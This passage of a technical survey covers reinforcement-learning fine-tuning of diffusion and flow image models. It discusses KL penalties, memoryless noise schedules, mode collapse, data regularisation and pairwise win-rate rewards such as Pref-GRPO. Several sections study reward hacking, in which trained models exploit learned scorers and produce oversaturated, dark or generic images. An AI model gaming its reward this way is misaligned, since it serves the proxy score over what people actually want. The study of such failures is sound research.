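The normalising constant Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the images x_0 that the reference model makes from the starting noise x_T, so each starting noise has its own constant. Noise that usually leads to high-scoring images should appear more often in the tilted distribution, but the sampler still draws it at the original rate.

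Suppose the reference model draws daylight and night signs equally often, night signs score 0.1 more, and β = 0.1. The tilted distribution contains 73 per cent night signs. The path penalty gives that result only if the starting noise has no influence on the kind of sign:

| Night signs from each of two equally likely starting noises, before training | Night signs overall at the optimum |
|---|---|
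| 50% and 50% | 73% |
| 10% and 90% | 60% |
| 0% and 100% | 50% |

The last row is for a deterministic sampler, where the starting noise determines the image. The reward then cannot change anything, because any departure from the reference path has an infinite penalty. This problem doesn't arise for language models, because they have no starting noise.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat the difference as a bias, since their goal is to sample from the tilted distribution. In this example, the difference keeps the mix closer to the reference, so it doesn't cause collapse. In general, the KL divergence between two sets of finished images can't exceed the divergence between the paths that made them. For the same β, a path penalty is therefore at least as strict as a penalty on the images.

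Their solution is a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much randomness early in denoising that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Z(x_T) is then the same for every start, and the optimum is exactly the tilted distribution. For a flow model with straight paths, with t running from 1 for noise to 0 for the image, the schedule is

σ_t = √( 2t/(1 − t) ).

After training with the memoryless noise schedule, developers can switch to any other sampler, including a deterministic one, and still draw from the tilted distribution. In a one-dimensional example, training with constant noise produced a distorted distribution, while the memoryless schedule produced the correct one.

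The Adjoint Matching algorithm carries the gradient of the reward at the finished image back along the path, using the reference model's dynamics. It then trains the change in velocity to match the result by least squares. The algorithm therefore needs a differentiable reward, although the argument about starting noise applies to any reward. A follow-up, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), also states that the memoryless schedule removes the bias, and derives the training loss for other noise schedules.

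Flow-GRPO's schedule, 0.7√(t/(1 − t)), has the same shape as the memoryless one but is half as large. It also meets Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' general condition, so in the limit of infinitely many steps it would erase the sample's dependence on the starting noise, but much more slowly. With only 10 steps, some of that dependence probably remains. Doubling the noise may not be practical with so few steps, since Liu and colleagues found no benefit in raising the coefficient above 0.7.

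### Where trained models lose coverage

A trained network may not reach the target even when the target is correct. Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, compared the β at which the exact optimum loses modes with the β at which a trained diffusion model loses them. The main test used alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with three groups of stable shapes, and a reward that pulled samples towards one target shape.

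The molecule's data first went through an autoencoder, a network that compresses them into a latent space, as image generators do with pictures. The usual autoencoder training pulls everything towards a single Gaussian distribution, called the prior, which can push separate modes into each other. Wang compared it with a mixture prior that gives each mode its own narrow Gaussian. The table gives the lowest β that preserved coverage:

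| Prior | Exact optimum | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.000024 | 0.224 |
| Mixture | 0.000035 | 0.00316 |

The trained model needed a penalty 71 times as strong to keep its modes with the Gaussian prior as with the mixture prior. At the exact optimum, the β below which modes are lost is almost the same for both priors, and far lower than in the trained model. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain. Wang considers the exact figure for the Gaussian prior unreliable because the modes overlap, and gives two figures for the mixture prior, 0.000035 and 0.0000605. Depending on which is used, the trained model with the mixture prior lost coverage at about 50 to 90 times the predicted β.

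The prediction was much more accurate for well-separated modes. Across 72 artificial distributions, the measured boundary averaged 2.4 times the predicted one. In a separate test, the measured boundary rose almost in proportion to the reward scale, as the formula for the tilted distribution implies. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty did not consistently help. At one reward scale, forward KL kept the modes at a β about a sixth as large as reverse KL needed, but at larger scales it needed a β about three times as large.

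Wang attributes the discrepancy to the trained policy, either because the network was too small or because training stopped before reaching the optimum. Changing the number of sampling steps from 25 to 400 did not move the boundary. But in the eight artificial cases used to isolate the cause, the trained model lost coverage at 0.22 to 0.65 times the predicted β, so it kept its modes under a weaker penalty than the exact optimum would. This is the opposite of what happened with the molecule. An undertrained policy could plausibly err in either direction, since it may not have moved far enough to lose a mode or may have lost one that the target keeps.

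The β values themselves cannot be applied to image generators. They come from a single-author preprint that used a two-layer network, 1,000 training steps and no images, and they depend on the scale of the reward used in that experiment.

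## KL penalties in diffusion experiments

With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution. In diffusion experiments, researchers choose β by trial and error, estimate the penalty from individual denoising steps, and usually stop training well before reaching that optimum. Their results are still fairly consistent. A penalty of the right strength slows learning but preserves image quality and, in the studies that measured it, most of the variety.

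### From one prompt to 45

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise ImageReward with a policy gradient and an explicit KL penalty. They applied the penalty to the denoising path, as the sum of the divergences at each step. Their method minimises

−α E[ r(x_0, c) ] + β Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ].

DPOK tested the KL penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, the model could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor, a held-out reward, though neither score measures how varied the images are.

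With 104 training prompts from MS-COCO captions, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with 183 from DrawBench it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic score rose by 0.04 both times. Fan and colleagues do not compare these larger runs with unpenalised ones, so it is unclear how much the KL penalty contributed to the stability of the aesthetic score.

In another example, training removed a whole kind of image for a good reason. Given the prompt "Four roses", the pretrained model tended to draw whiskey, because there is a whiskey brand with that name. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A measure of variety relative to the pretrained model might count the missing whiskey images as a loss.

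Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, built the penalty into a regression problem. For two denoising paths a and b with the same prompt, the optimum of the penalised objective satisfies

log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − log( π(b)/π_ref(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

This equation is the logarithm of the earlier formula for the odds between two images, applied to denoising paths, so the unknown normalising constant again cancels. Their method, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), generates images in batches and trains the model to make the left side match the right side for every pair of images with the same prompt.

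"PRDP: Proximal Reward Difference Prediction for Large-Scale Reward Finetuning of Diffusion Models" compares PRDP with DDPO on the aesthetic task, using 45 animal names as prompts and 128,000 reward queries for each method. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, eventually generated similar images regardless of the prompt. PRDP, with a KL penalty weight of β = 10, still generated the requested animals and substantially raised the aesthetic score.

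This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the algorithms differ in other ways. But Deng and colleagues also ran PRDP with β = 0.1, and it collapsed in the same way as DDPO, at an even higher aesthetic score. Increasing β improved the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore results. The strength of the penalty therefore determined whether PRDP collapsed, at least across prompts. Deng and colleagues did not report how varied the images were for each animal.

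When Deng and colleagues trained PRDP on HPSv2 without clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, the images quickly turned into meaningless noise, even though the objective still included the KL term. A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, but it cannot guarantee that large, noisy updates will reach that policy.

### A strength that suits one model and breaks another

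Jena and colleagues added a KL penalty to DRaFT, which backpropagates through the reward network. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, with eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced high-quality images at a strength of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1, although the two models have closely related architectures.

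This breakdown is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point. As the penalty grows, the best policy approaches the pretrained model. The breakdown must therefore come from the training process, perhaps because large penalty gradients make the updates overshoot.

Each penalty strength needed its own run of four hours on eight H100 processors, or 32 GPU hours. Trying all eight strengths on both models and both rewards would take 1,024 GPU hours. The compute required is a practical objection to KL penalties, since a developer cannot assume that a strength tuned on one model will work on the next.

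Jena and colleagues propose annealed importance guidance (AIG), which leaves training unpenalised and adds the restraint when the model generates images. At each denoising step, the sampler combines the predictions of the pretrained model and the reward-trained one:

prediction = γ(t) × pretrained + (1 − γ(t)) × trained.

The weight γ(t) starts at 1 for pure noise and falls to 0 by the finished image. The pretrained model therefore determines the broad composition, and the reward-trained model refines it. Users can try different schedules without retraining, but the sampler must run both models at any step where it mixes their predictions.

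To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared the images' features with those of images from the pretrained model. One measure was recall, the share of the pretrained model's range that the new images still cover. They also devised a spectral distance, which compares how widely the two sets of features spread along each of their main directions. Shifting or rotating a whole set of features doesn't change this distance, so a model can adopt a new style without increasing it as long as its images remain equally spread out.

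Across settings, AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and these measures than either a KL penalty or scaling down the LoRA correction. However, Jena and colleagues passed gradients through only the last denoising step, apparently for the penalty as well as the reward. If so, the penalty could affect the early steps, where they want the most restraint, only through the shared weights. A KL penalty applied directly to the early steps might have done better.

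In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. This supports restraining the trained model, but does not show that AIG is better than a KL penalty, because the study compared AIG only with unrestrained DRaFT.

### What a fixed penalty did to diversity

He and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO at β = 0 and β = 0.01, using the same number of steps and not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation in either case. They measured diversity with the same DINOv3 metric as before.

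| Run | Score on trained task | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| 600 steps on text, β = 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| 600 steps on text, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| 2,000 steps on GenEval, β = 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
| 2,000 steps on GenEval, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |

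On GenEval, the model trained with a KL penalty lost almost no diversity, while the model trained without one lost more than a quarter. On text, the penalty prevented about four fifths of the loss of diversity. Both penalised models also scored higher than the pretrained model on HPSv3 and ImageReward.

The KL penalty also reduced the gain on the trained task. The penalised GenEval model made 58 per cent of the gain made without the penalty, and the penalised text model made 82 per cent. Some of the preserved diversity could reflect this slower progress, since the unpenalised model must also have been more varied when its GenEval score was still 0.81.

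If diversity fell in proportion to the gain in score, a rough estimate of the unpenalised models' diversity is 18.4 at a GenEval score of 0.81 and 19.8 at a text score of 0.86. The penalised models had diversities of 21.7 and 21.3. The penalty therefore seems to preserve more diversity than slower training alone would, unless the unpenalised models lost most of their diversity near the end of training. Measuring diversity at several points during each run would show whether they did.

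These results are evidence against the general claim that KL penalties do not protect diversity. They are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' narrower argument that the target distribution becomes too concentrated when β is small relative to differences in reward. In a small simulation by He and colleagues, a large β barely let the reward rise and a small β caused severe mode collapse. The image results may also miss some loss of diversity, because an average distance can stay high while a rare kind of image disappears.

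He and colleagues make a different complaint, that a fixed penalty keeps the policy near the reference model and prevents it from learning anything new. Their counting experiment, with training prompts for one to nine objects, supports this only for the stronger of two penalties:

| Run (2,000 steps) | Accuracy on trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
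| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At β = 0.01, the model learned the trained task more slowly than the unpenalised model but matched it on the new counts. To address the slowdown, the paper proposes penalising only images with suspicious rewards and updating the reference model during training.

### Why a published β does not give the target

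Putting these values of β into the formula for the tilted distribution shows how varied the optimal policy would be, but the trained model may be far from that policy. For a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.01, the optimal policy is about 10⁴³ times as likely to produce a passing image as a failing one that the reference model draws equally often. Even if the reference model passed only once in a hundred attempts, the optimal policy would practically always pass, but the GenEval model trained at β = 0.01 scored 0.81.

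Unfinished training is the most likely reason. Liu and colleagues' penalised model, which trained for longer, reached 0.95 with a coefficient of 0.04. But the two coefficients are not directly comparable, because they divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which lowers the effective β whenever that deviation is below 1. The diversity of 21.73 is therefore for a partly trained policy and could have changed with more training.

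The coefficient's meaning also depends on how the code combines the denoising steps. In PRDP, the formula sums the log-ratios over all 50 steps, but the published code averages them. Matching the average to a reward difference divided by 10 is the same as matching the sum to that difference divided by 0.2. If nothing else in the code averages the probabilities, the β in the formula is 0.2 rather than 10. With β = 10, a lead of one point on the aesthetic score would make an image only 1.1 times as likely. With β = 0.2, it makes the image 148 times as likely, which fits much better with the large rise in score.

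Deng and colleagues used far smaller KL coefficients, as low as 0.000003, when they trained on preference scores. At that value, even after the same correction, the optimal model under the formula would produce almost only the highest-scoring images. Their trained models still made good images for a wide range of prompts, presumably because clipping and a limited number of updates kept them far from the optimum.

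Other methods change the scale differently. Fan and colleagues give the reward a weight α, so the temperature in their objective is β/α. Jena and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions equally at every step, whereas the exact KL divergence weights each step according to its noise level. The value of 10 in *PRDP* is therefore hardly comparable to the value of 10 for SDXL.

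A subtler problem is that many programs do not follow the full gradient of the penalty. Changing an early denoising step affects the penalty at that step, but it also affects later penalties by changing which noisy images the policy produces. Fan and colleagues drop the term for this later effect from the exact gradient to make training more efficient. The usual GRPO loss also omits this effect, since it differentiates the penalty only at noisy images that the policy has already drawn.

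Suppose the first step of a two-step process chooses between day and night, with equal probability in the reference model. All day signs score 0.8. Half the night signs are legible and score 1, and the rest score 0. At β = 0.1, the policy learns to draw almost only legible night signs in the second step, which incurs a KL penalty. The tilted distribution accounts for this penalty and favours night over day by 3.7 to 1. With the missing term, the first step is trained on the higher reward for night signs without the later penalty, so the ratio rises to 7.4 to 1 and the policy becomes more concentrated than β suggests.

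Deng and colleagues prove that a model that predicted reward differences perfectly would sample whole denoising paths from the tilted distribution. Perfect prediction is usually impossible, however, because the distribution of starting noise is fixed, which causes the bias that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identified.

### Penalising with real data

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that a reverse-KL penalty can fail to keep generated images realistic. The penalty compares the policy's predictions with the reference model's on noisy images that the policy has produced. As training shifts those images towards kinds that were rare or absent in the reference model's pretraining data, the reference model's predictions become unreliable. The two models' predictions can then agree closely at each step while leading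 to an image that looks nothing like a real one.

Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5, a model meant to generate physically realistic videos. With what they considered a very large β of 0.1, the KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures. They conclude that controlling the reverse KL is not enough.

A stable KL divergence can still be large. If each of 40 denoising steps contributes 0.25, the total is 10, which is enough for a policy to always produce something that the reference model produces only once in 22,000 samples. The penalty can measure the distance from the reference model correctly and still permit bad videos, because small changes at each step accumulate and the reference model is itself an imperfect guide to what is real.

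Data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) instead uses the forward KL, measured on real images or videos. For a diffusion model, minimising this KL is equivalent to ordinary pretraining on those examples. The reference model does not need to run during training. If the original data are unavailable, developers can use the reference model to generate a synthetic dataset beforehand.

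A forward-KL penalty normally leads to a different target from the tilted distribution. Ye and colleagues correct this by transforming the reward, so that the objective becomes

E_π[ −exp( −(r(x) − b)/β ) ] − KL(π_data, π),

where b = β log E_data[ exp(r(x)/β) ]. The incentive to draw an image x more often is then −exp(−(r(x) − b)/β) + π_data(x)/π(x). It is zero for every image when

π(x) = π_data(x) exp( (r(x) − b)/β ),

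which is the tilted distribution with real data in place of the reference model. The transformed reward can never exceed zero, so an extremely overrated image gains only a limited amount.

The paper's training algorithm does not include this transform. It divides the ordinary group-relative advantage by β and adds the pretraining loss. Its exact optimum should therefore resemble that of a plain forward-KL penalty, under which one garbled image made up most of the samples in the earlier example. The theorem alone does not explain why DDRL works. A simpler explanation may be that every update also trains the network on real videos, which keeps its shared weights from drifting towards noise.

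DDRL's results are encouraging, whatever the explanation for them. After 256 training iterations on the video task, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO achieved higher rewards than the starting model, but people consistently preferred the starting model's videos. Flow-GRPO's videos were blurry and jittery, and DanceGRPO's were overcoloured and stylised. Ye and colleagues report that adjusting the penalty, learning rate and length of training did not solve the problem. DDRL also raised the reward, but people preferred its videos to the starting model's. The experiments used over a million GPU hours and 10,000 double-blind human votes, far more evidence than most work on this subject offers.

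Those votes compare individual videos, so they are strong evidence about reward hacking and weak evidence about mode collapse. Real data can increase variety by restoring kinds of output that the reference model has lost, but a small, carefully chosen dataset of polished videos would reduce it by pulling the policy towards that one look.

Fan and colleagues had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They saw measuring the penalty on the policy's new samples as an advantage, and found that a penalty on a fixed set of images improved the aesthetic score but usually lowered ImageReward. But in that comparison, the reward also came only from the fixed images. DDRL uses existing data only for the penalty and measures the reward on new samples, so the policy can still learn from images that the old model would never have made.

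### When the reference model moves

Some recent methods measure the penalty against a recent copy of the policy, because the original model becomes a poor comparison as training progresses. This lets the policy keep improving, but the penalty does less to keep it close to the original model. Suppose β is 0.5 and each round of training reaches its tilted distribution before the program resets the reference to the new policy. If one image's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the first round multiplies its odds relative to the other image by 1.22. After 50 rounds, those odds have been multiplied by 22,000, the same as after a single round with β = 0.01.

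*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) to try to control this drift. CRD extends the idea behind PRDP from pairs to groups. It subtracts a weighted group average from both the rewards and the estimated log-ratios, which removes the unknown constant, and trains the model to make the two sets of differences match. It estimates the log-ratios by adding noise to finished images and comparing how well the current policy and the moving reference remove it, so it doesn't need to store denoising paths.

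CRD adds a second KL penalty, measured from the fixed pretrained model. In an idealised version where training converges and both penalties are reverse KLs, the first penalty's moving reference eventually coincides with the policy, and that penalty vanishes. The policy is then the tilted distribution of the pretrained model, with the fixed penalty's coefficient as β. The moving penalty therefore mainly controls how quickly training reaches this distribution.

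Zhu and colleagues also adapt the strength of the fixed penalty to the reward, so that it restrains the policy less early in training and more once the policy might exploit the reward function. They also separate the model that generates the training images from the moving reference. If the reference follows the current policy too closely, the log-ratio between them falls almost to zero and training becomes unstable.

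The fixed penalty compares the policy with the pretrained model as people normally use it, with classifier-free guidance. Guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, which makes images follow the prompt more closely. To save computation, the policy trains without guidance, so the penalty pushes it to match the guided model's outputs unaided. But strong guidance usually reduces variety, so the penalty may pull the policy toward less varied images than the unguided pretrained model produces.

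Zhu and colleagues report fast training, rewards competitive with the best existing methods, and less reward hacking on held-out preference scores when they train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and text rendering. The held-out scores support the claim about quality, but they do not measure how much variety the fixed penalty preserved.

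## Pairwise preference rewards

Unlike a KL penalty, Pref-GRPO changes the reward itself. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a fix for one cause of reward hacking. Li and colleagues list pairwise preference rewards among the remedies that still optimise a scalar and therefore still risk mode collapse.

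### The illusory advantage

Preference scorers often give nearly equal scores to similar images made for the same prompt. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns negligible differences into large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and say it drives the policy towards trivial cues and any slight bias in the scorer. Their setup probably adds to the problem, because the eight images in each group start from the same noise and so tend to look alike.

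Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on two learned scores. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model used here to score one image at a time, the reward also rose while the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier deterioration with HPSv2 to its scores varying less within a group than UnifiedReward's.

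A small spread in scores cannot explain the damage by itself. If a scorer divided all its scores by ten, each image's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation, σ, would both shrink tenfold, so every advantage would stay the same. The paper's equations make the size of the update proportional to 1/σ, but this treats the distance from the mean as fixed.

The diagnosis works better as a comparison between groups, since GRPO gives near-ties the same advantages as clear differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that wide score gaps are more likely to lead to real improvements, while narrow ones may be noise in the scorer. Groups of near-ties therefore give the scorer's errors too much influence.

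### Rewarding the share of comparisons won

For a group of G images, the win rate of image i is

w_i = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1).

The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that looks at two images together and chooses the better one. A group of eight images has 28 pairs, and an image that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 0.71. GRPO then uses the win rates as rewards.

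Wang and colleagues give three reasons to expect an improvement. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their variance within a group is larger. They don't depend on how far one image outscores another, which should make them less sensitive to small errors in a score. They also resemble the way people judge similar pictures, since choosing between two images is easier than scoring each consistently.

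The comparisons take time, but less than you might expect from how many there are. In a timing test with eight images per group, computing the reward took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### The measured gains

Most of the evidence comes from UniGenBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduce in the same paper. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five points to check, such as whether a character has the right expression. Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether each image satisfies each point. Its results matched the majority judgment of five human annotators in 83 per cent of 400 test cases.

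| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rate from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

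A model trained with Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than one trained on UnifiedReward's scores. The gain was 12.69 points for rendering text and 12.04 for logical reasoning, but less than one point for grammar and world knowledge. The same pipeline produced the training prompts and the benchmark's prompts, although no prompt appeared in both sets. The gains were smaller on two outside benchmarks, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

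The quality scores are weak evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids reward hacking, because they also rose in the runs that Wang and colleagues describe as hacked. Training on HPSv2 increased PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and lowered only the two alignment benchmarks in the table, although the images were oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward improved every measurement but darkened the images. The main evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids these faults is therefore the sample images, which keep the normal look of FLUX.1-dev.

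Wang and colleagues report no measure of diversity. They generated four images for each test prompt, enough for a rough measure, but used them only to average scores. A model that drew the same good image four times would score no worse on any of their measures. Diversity is worth measuring for this base model because Chen and colleagues found that training it on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO removed three quarters of its style coverage.

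### The same advantages from different numbers

A short calculation, which does not appear in *Pref-GRPO*, casts doubt on its explanation of the gains. Suppose four images score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, and the judge ranks them in the same order:

| Score | Advantage from the scores | Win rate | Advantage from the win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.302 | −0.45 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
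| 0.303 | +0.45 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 0.304 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.34 |

Converting the scores to win rates increases the standard deviation from 0.0011 to 0.37, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. The larger variance therefore cannot explain the improvement. With a pass-or-fail check, the conversion has no effect because the reward takes only two values both before and after it.

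When scores are not evenly spaced, converting them to win rates changes the advantages. Suppose seven of eight images score from 0.300 to 0.306 in steps of 0.001, and the eighth scores 0.340. With raw scores, the eighth image has an advantage of +2.62 and the other seven range from −0.62 to −0.13. With win rates, the eighth has +1.53 and the others range from −1.53 to +1.09. Win rates cap the reward for an outlier, which helps if the scorer has badly overrated that image. But they also magnify the tiny differences among the other seven, which is the problem Pref-GRPO is supposed to solve.

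Noisy or tied comparisons could help too. A judge that cannot tell two images apart may declare a tie or choose at random, and random choices tend to cancel out over many groups. A pointwise scorer with a slight bias towards dark pictures would score the darker image slightly higher every time. This advantage disappears if the pairwise judge also has a consistent bias.

Finally, UnifiedReward-Think may be a better judge than the pointwise scorers. Wang and colleagues ran a control for this, shown in the fourth row of the earlier table, which kept UnifiedReward as the judge and only converted its scores to win rates. The conversion raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, or 12 per cent of Pref-GRPO's full gain over training on the scores. On GenEval it accounted for 26 per cent of the gain. Two of the paper's tables give different UniGenBench scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev, 61.30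 and 60.97, so a difference of 0.70 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the measurement.

Wang and colleagues conclude instead that fitting relative preferences is the "key stabilizing factor". Their sample images support this to some extent, because converting scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. The conversion could have done this by capping outliers, if the darkest images had unusually high scores. However, the benchmark gains seem to come mostly from the judge.

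They also tested robustness by reversing 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random. The UniGenBench score dropped only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals make training noisier but do not favour any kind of image. Reward hacking depends on the judge making the same mistake repeatedly, which this test does not cover.

### Dropping the group's standard deviation

If near-ties carry too much weight, a simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four images above then get advantages of ±0.0015 and ±0.0005, while four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get ±0.3 and ±0.1. He and colleagues prefer this remedy to Pref-GRPO, which they consider computationally demanding and limited to preference-based rewards. They overstate the limitation, since any score can be used to rank images.

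In their unpenalised runs, the change raised final diversity from 18.15 to 19.37 on text and from 15.6 to 15.91 on GenEval. This prevented a third of the diversity loss on text but only 5 per cent on GenEval. The change lowered the score on each trained task by just 0.01.

These results are weak evidence about the illusory advantage, because He and colleagues did not train on a learned preference score. Text and object checks produce exact ties and large gaps more often than tiny differences. With such rewards, dividing by the standard deviation instead magnifies rare failures. If 23 of 24 images pass a pass-or-fail check, the one that fails gets an advantage of −4.80, compared with −0.96 without the division.

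Sun and colleagues tried to improve on plain removal, which makes training sensitive to the scale of the reward. Their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), uses the standard deviation of the whole batch to set the scale. It also replaces the difference Δr between an image's reward and the group mean with

sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ),

where γ is positive. If γ were 1, a lead ten times as large would count a hundred times as much. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after training with SLAS and 0.54 after training with DanceGRPO. The method assumes that large leads are more trustworthy than small ones. This is reasonable for random errors, but an image that the scorer badly overrates also has a large lead, and SLAS would reinforce it even more strongly.

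*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) also links near-equal rewards to hacking, such as generic, average-looking faces. It keeps a separate scale for each group but changes the formula, so a group with a few clear standouts has more influence than one whose advantages are spread evenly.

It is also uncertain how often training divides by a tiny group deviation in practice. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *CANDOR* that Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the usual formula uses the group's. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.05, the four near-tied images would get advantages of only ±0.03 and ±0.01. The equations in *Pref-GRPO* use the group's deviation, but if its Flow-GRPO baselines ran with the batch-wide setting, a tiny group deviation cannot have caused their oversaturated and dark images. In that case, win rates would give near-ties more weight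 than the scores did, because every strictly ranked group has the same spread of win rates.

### A reward that cannot rise

Write P(x ≻ y) for the probability that the judge prefers image x to image y. For any pair,

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ x) = 1.

If both images come from the same policy, these two probabilities have the same average, so the policy's average win rate against itself is always 0.5, regardless of image quality.

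As a result, the training curve cannot show a rising proxy reward, the usual sign of reward hacking. To find out whether the policy has improved by the judge's standard, developers would have to compare it with a fixed opponent, such as the reference model.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze GRPO with such a reward in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Because the win rates in a group have a constant sum, no change to the policy can raise their average, so the true gradient of that average is zero. GRPO still learns because it rewards each image for beating the others in its group, which is in effect a zero-sum tournament. For a group of eight, subtracting the group mean gives the expected update 8/7 of the weight it would have if each image were compared with a fixed set of opponents.

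Gao and colleagues regard the tournament as a flaw when a reward is meant to benefit the whole group, but with win rates, the designer wants images to compete. The equilibrium of this contest is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. The effect on variety depends on what that equilibrium looks like.

### Why the winner takes everything

Suppose one image x* beats every other image with a probability above one half. For any policy π, the win rate of x* against π is

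P(x* ≻ π) = ½ π(x*) + Σ_{y ≠ x*} π(y) P(x* ≻ y).

This exceeds one half unless π always draws x*, so any other policy loses to x*, and the only equilibrium is to draw x* every time. If the judge ranks images by a scalar score and a single image scores highest, that image is x*, so the optimum is the same as when training maximises the score directly.

The winning margin can be small. Suppose people prefer a night sign to a daylight sign in 60 per cent of comparisons, and choose evenly between two signs of the same kind. If the policy draws night signs with probability p, the expected win rates are

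night: 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p), and daylight: 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p).

The difference is always 0.1, so the incentive to draw more night signs does not weaken as daylight signs become rarer. The same is true with a scalar reward. At the optimum, a policy trained on these preferences never draws a daylight sign, even though people preferred the daylight sign in 40% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues' claim is therefore right in this case. Each image still receives a single number, and maximising that number leaves only one kind of image. But unlike an ordinary scalar reward, a win rate depends on what else the policy generates, and this can preserve variety if the judge's preferences have the right structure.

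### Preferences that run in a circle

If raters usually prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scalar score can represent their preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this limitation as a decisive drawback of methods that assume an underlying score, since real preferences may contain cycles. In such a cycle, a policy that always generates the same one of these images would lose to another policy. For example, a policy that always generates A would lose to one that always generates C.

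In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train language models towards such an equilibrium, and showed how differences between people can produce a cycle. One version of their example has three answers and three groups of people. The first group, 30 per cent of the population, always prefers answer 2 to answer 1. The second, 35 per cent, always prefers 1 to 3, and the third, also 35 per cent, always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs.

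A scalar reward fitted to these choices scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises it always gives answer 1. The equilibrium of the comparison game gives answers 1 and 2 with a probability of 35 per cent each and answer 3 with 30 per cent. These probabilities change smoothly if the groups change slightly in size, whereas the scalar optimum jumps from answer 1 to answer 2 once the first group becomes slightly larger than the other two.

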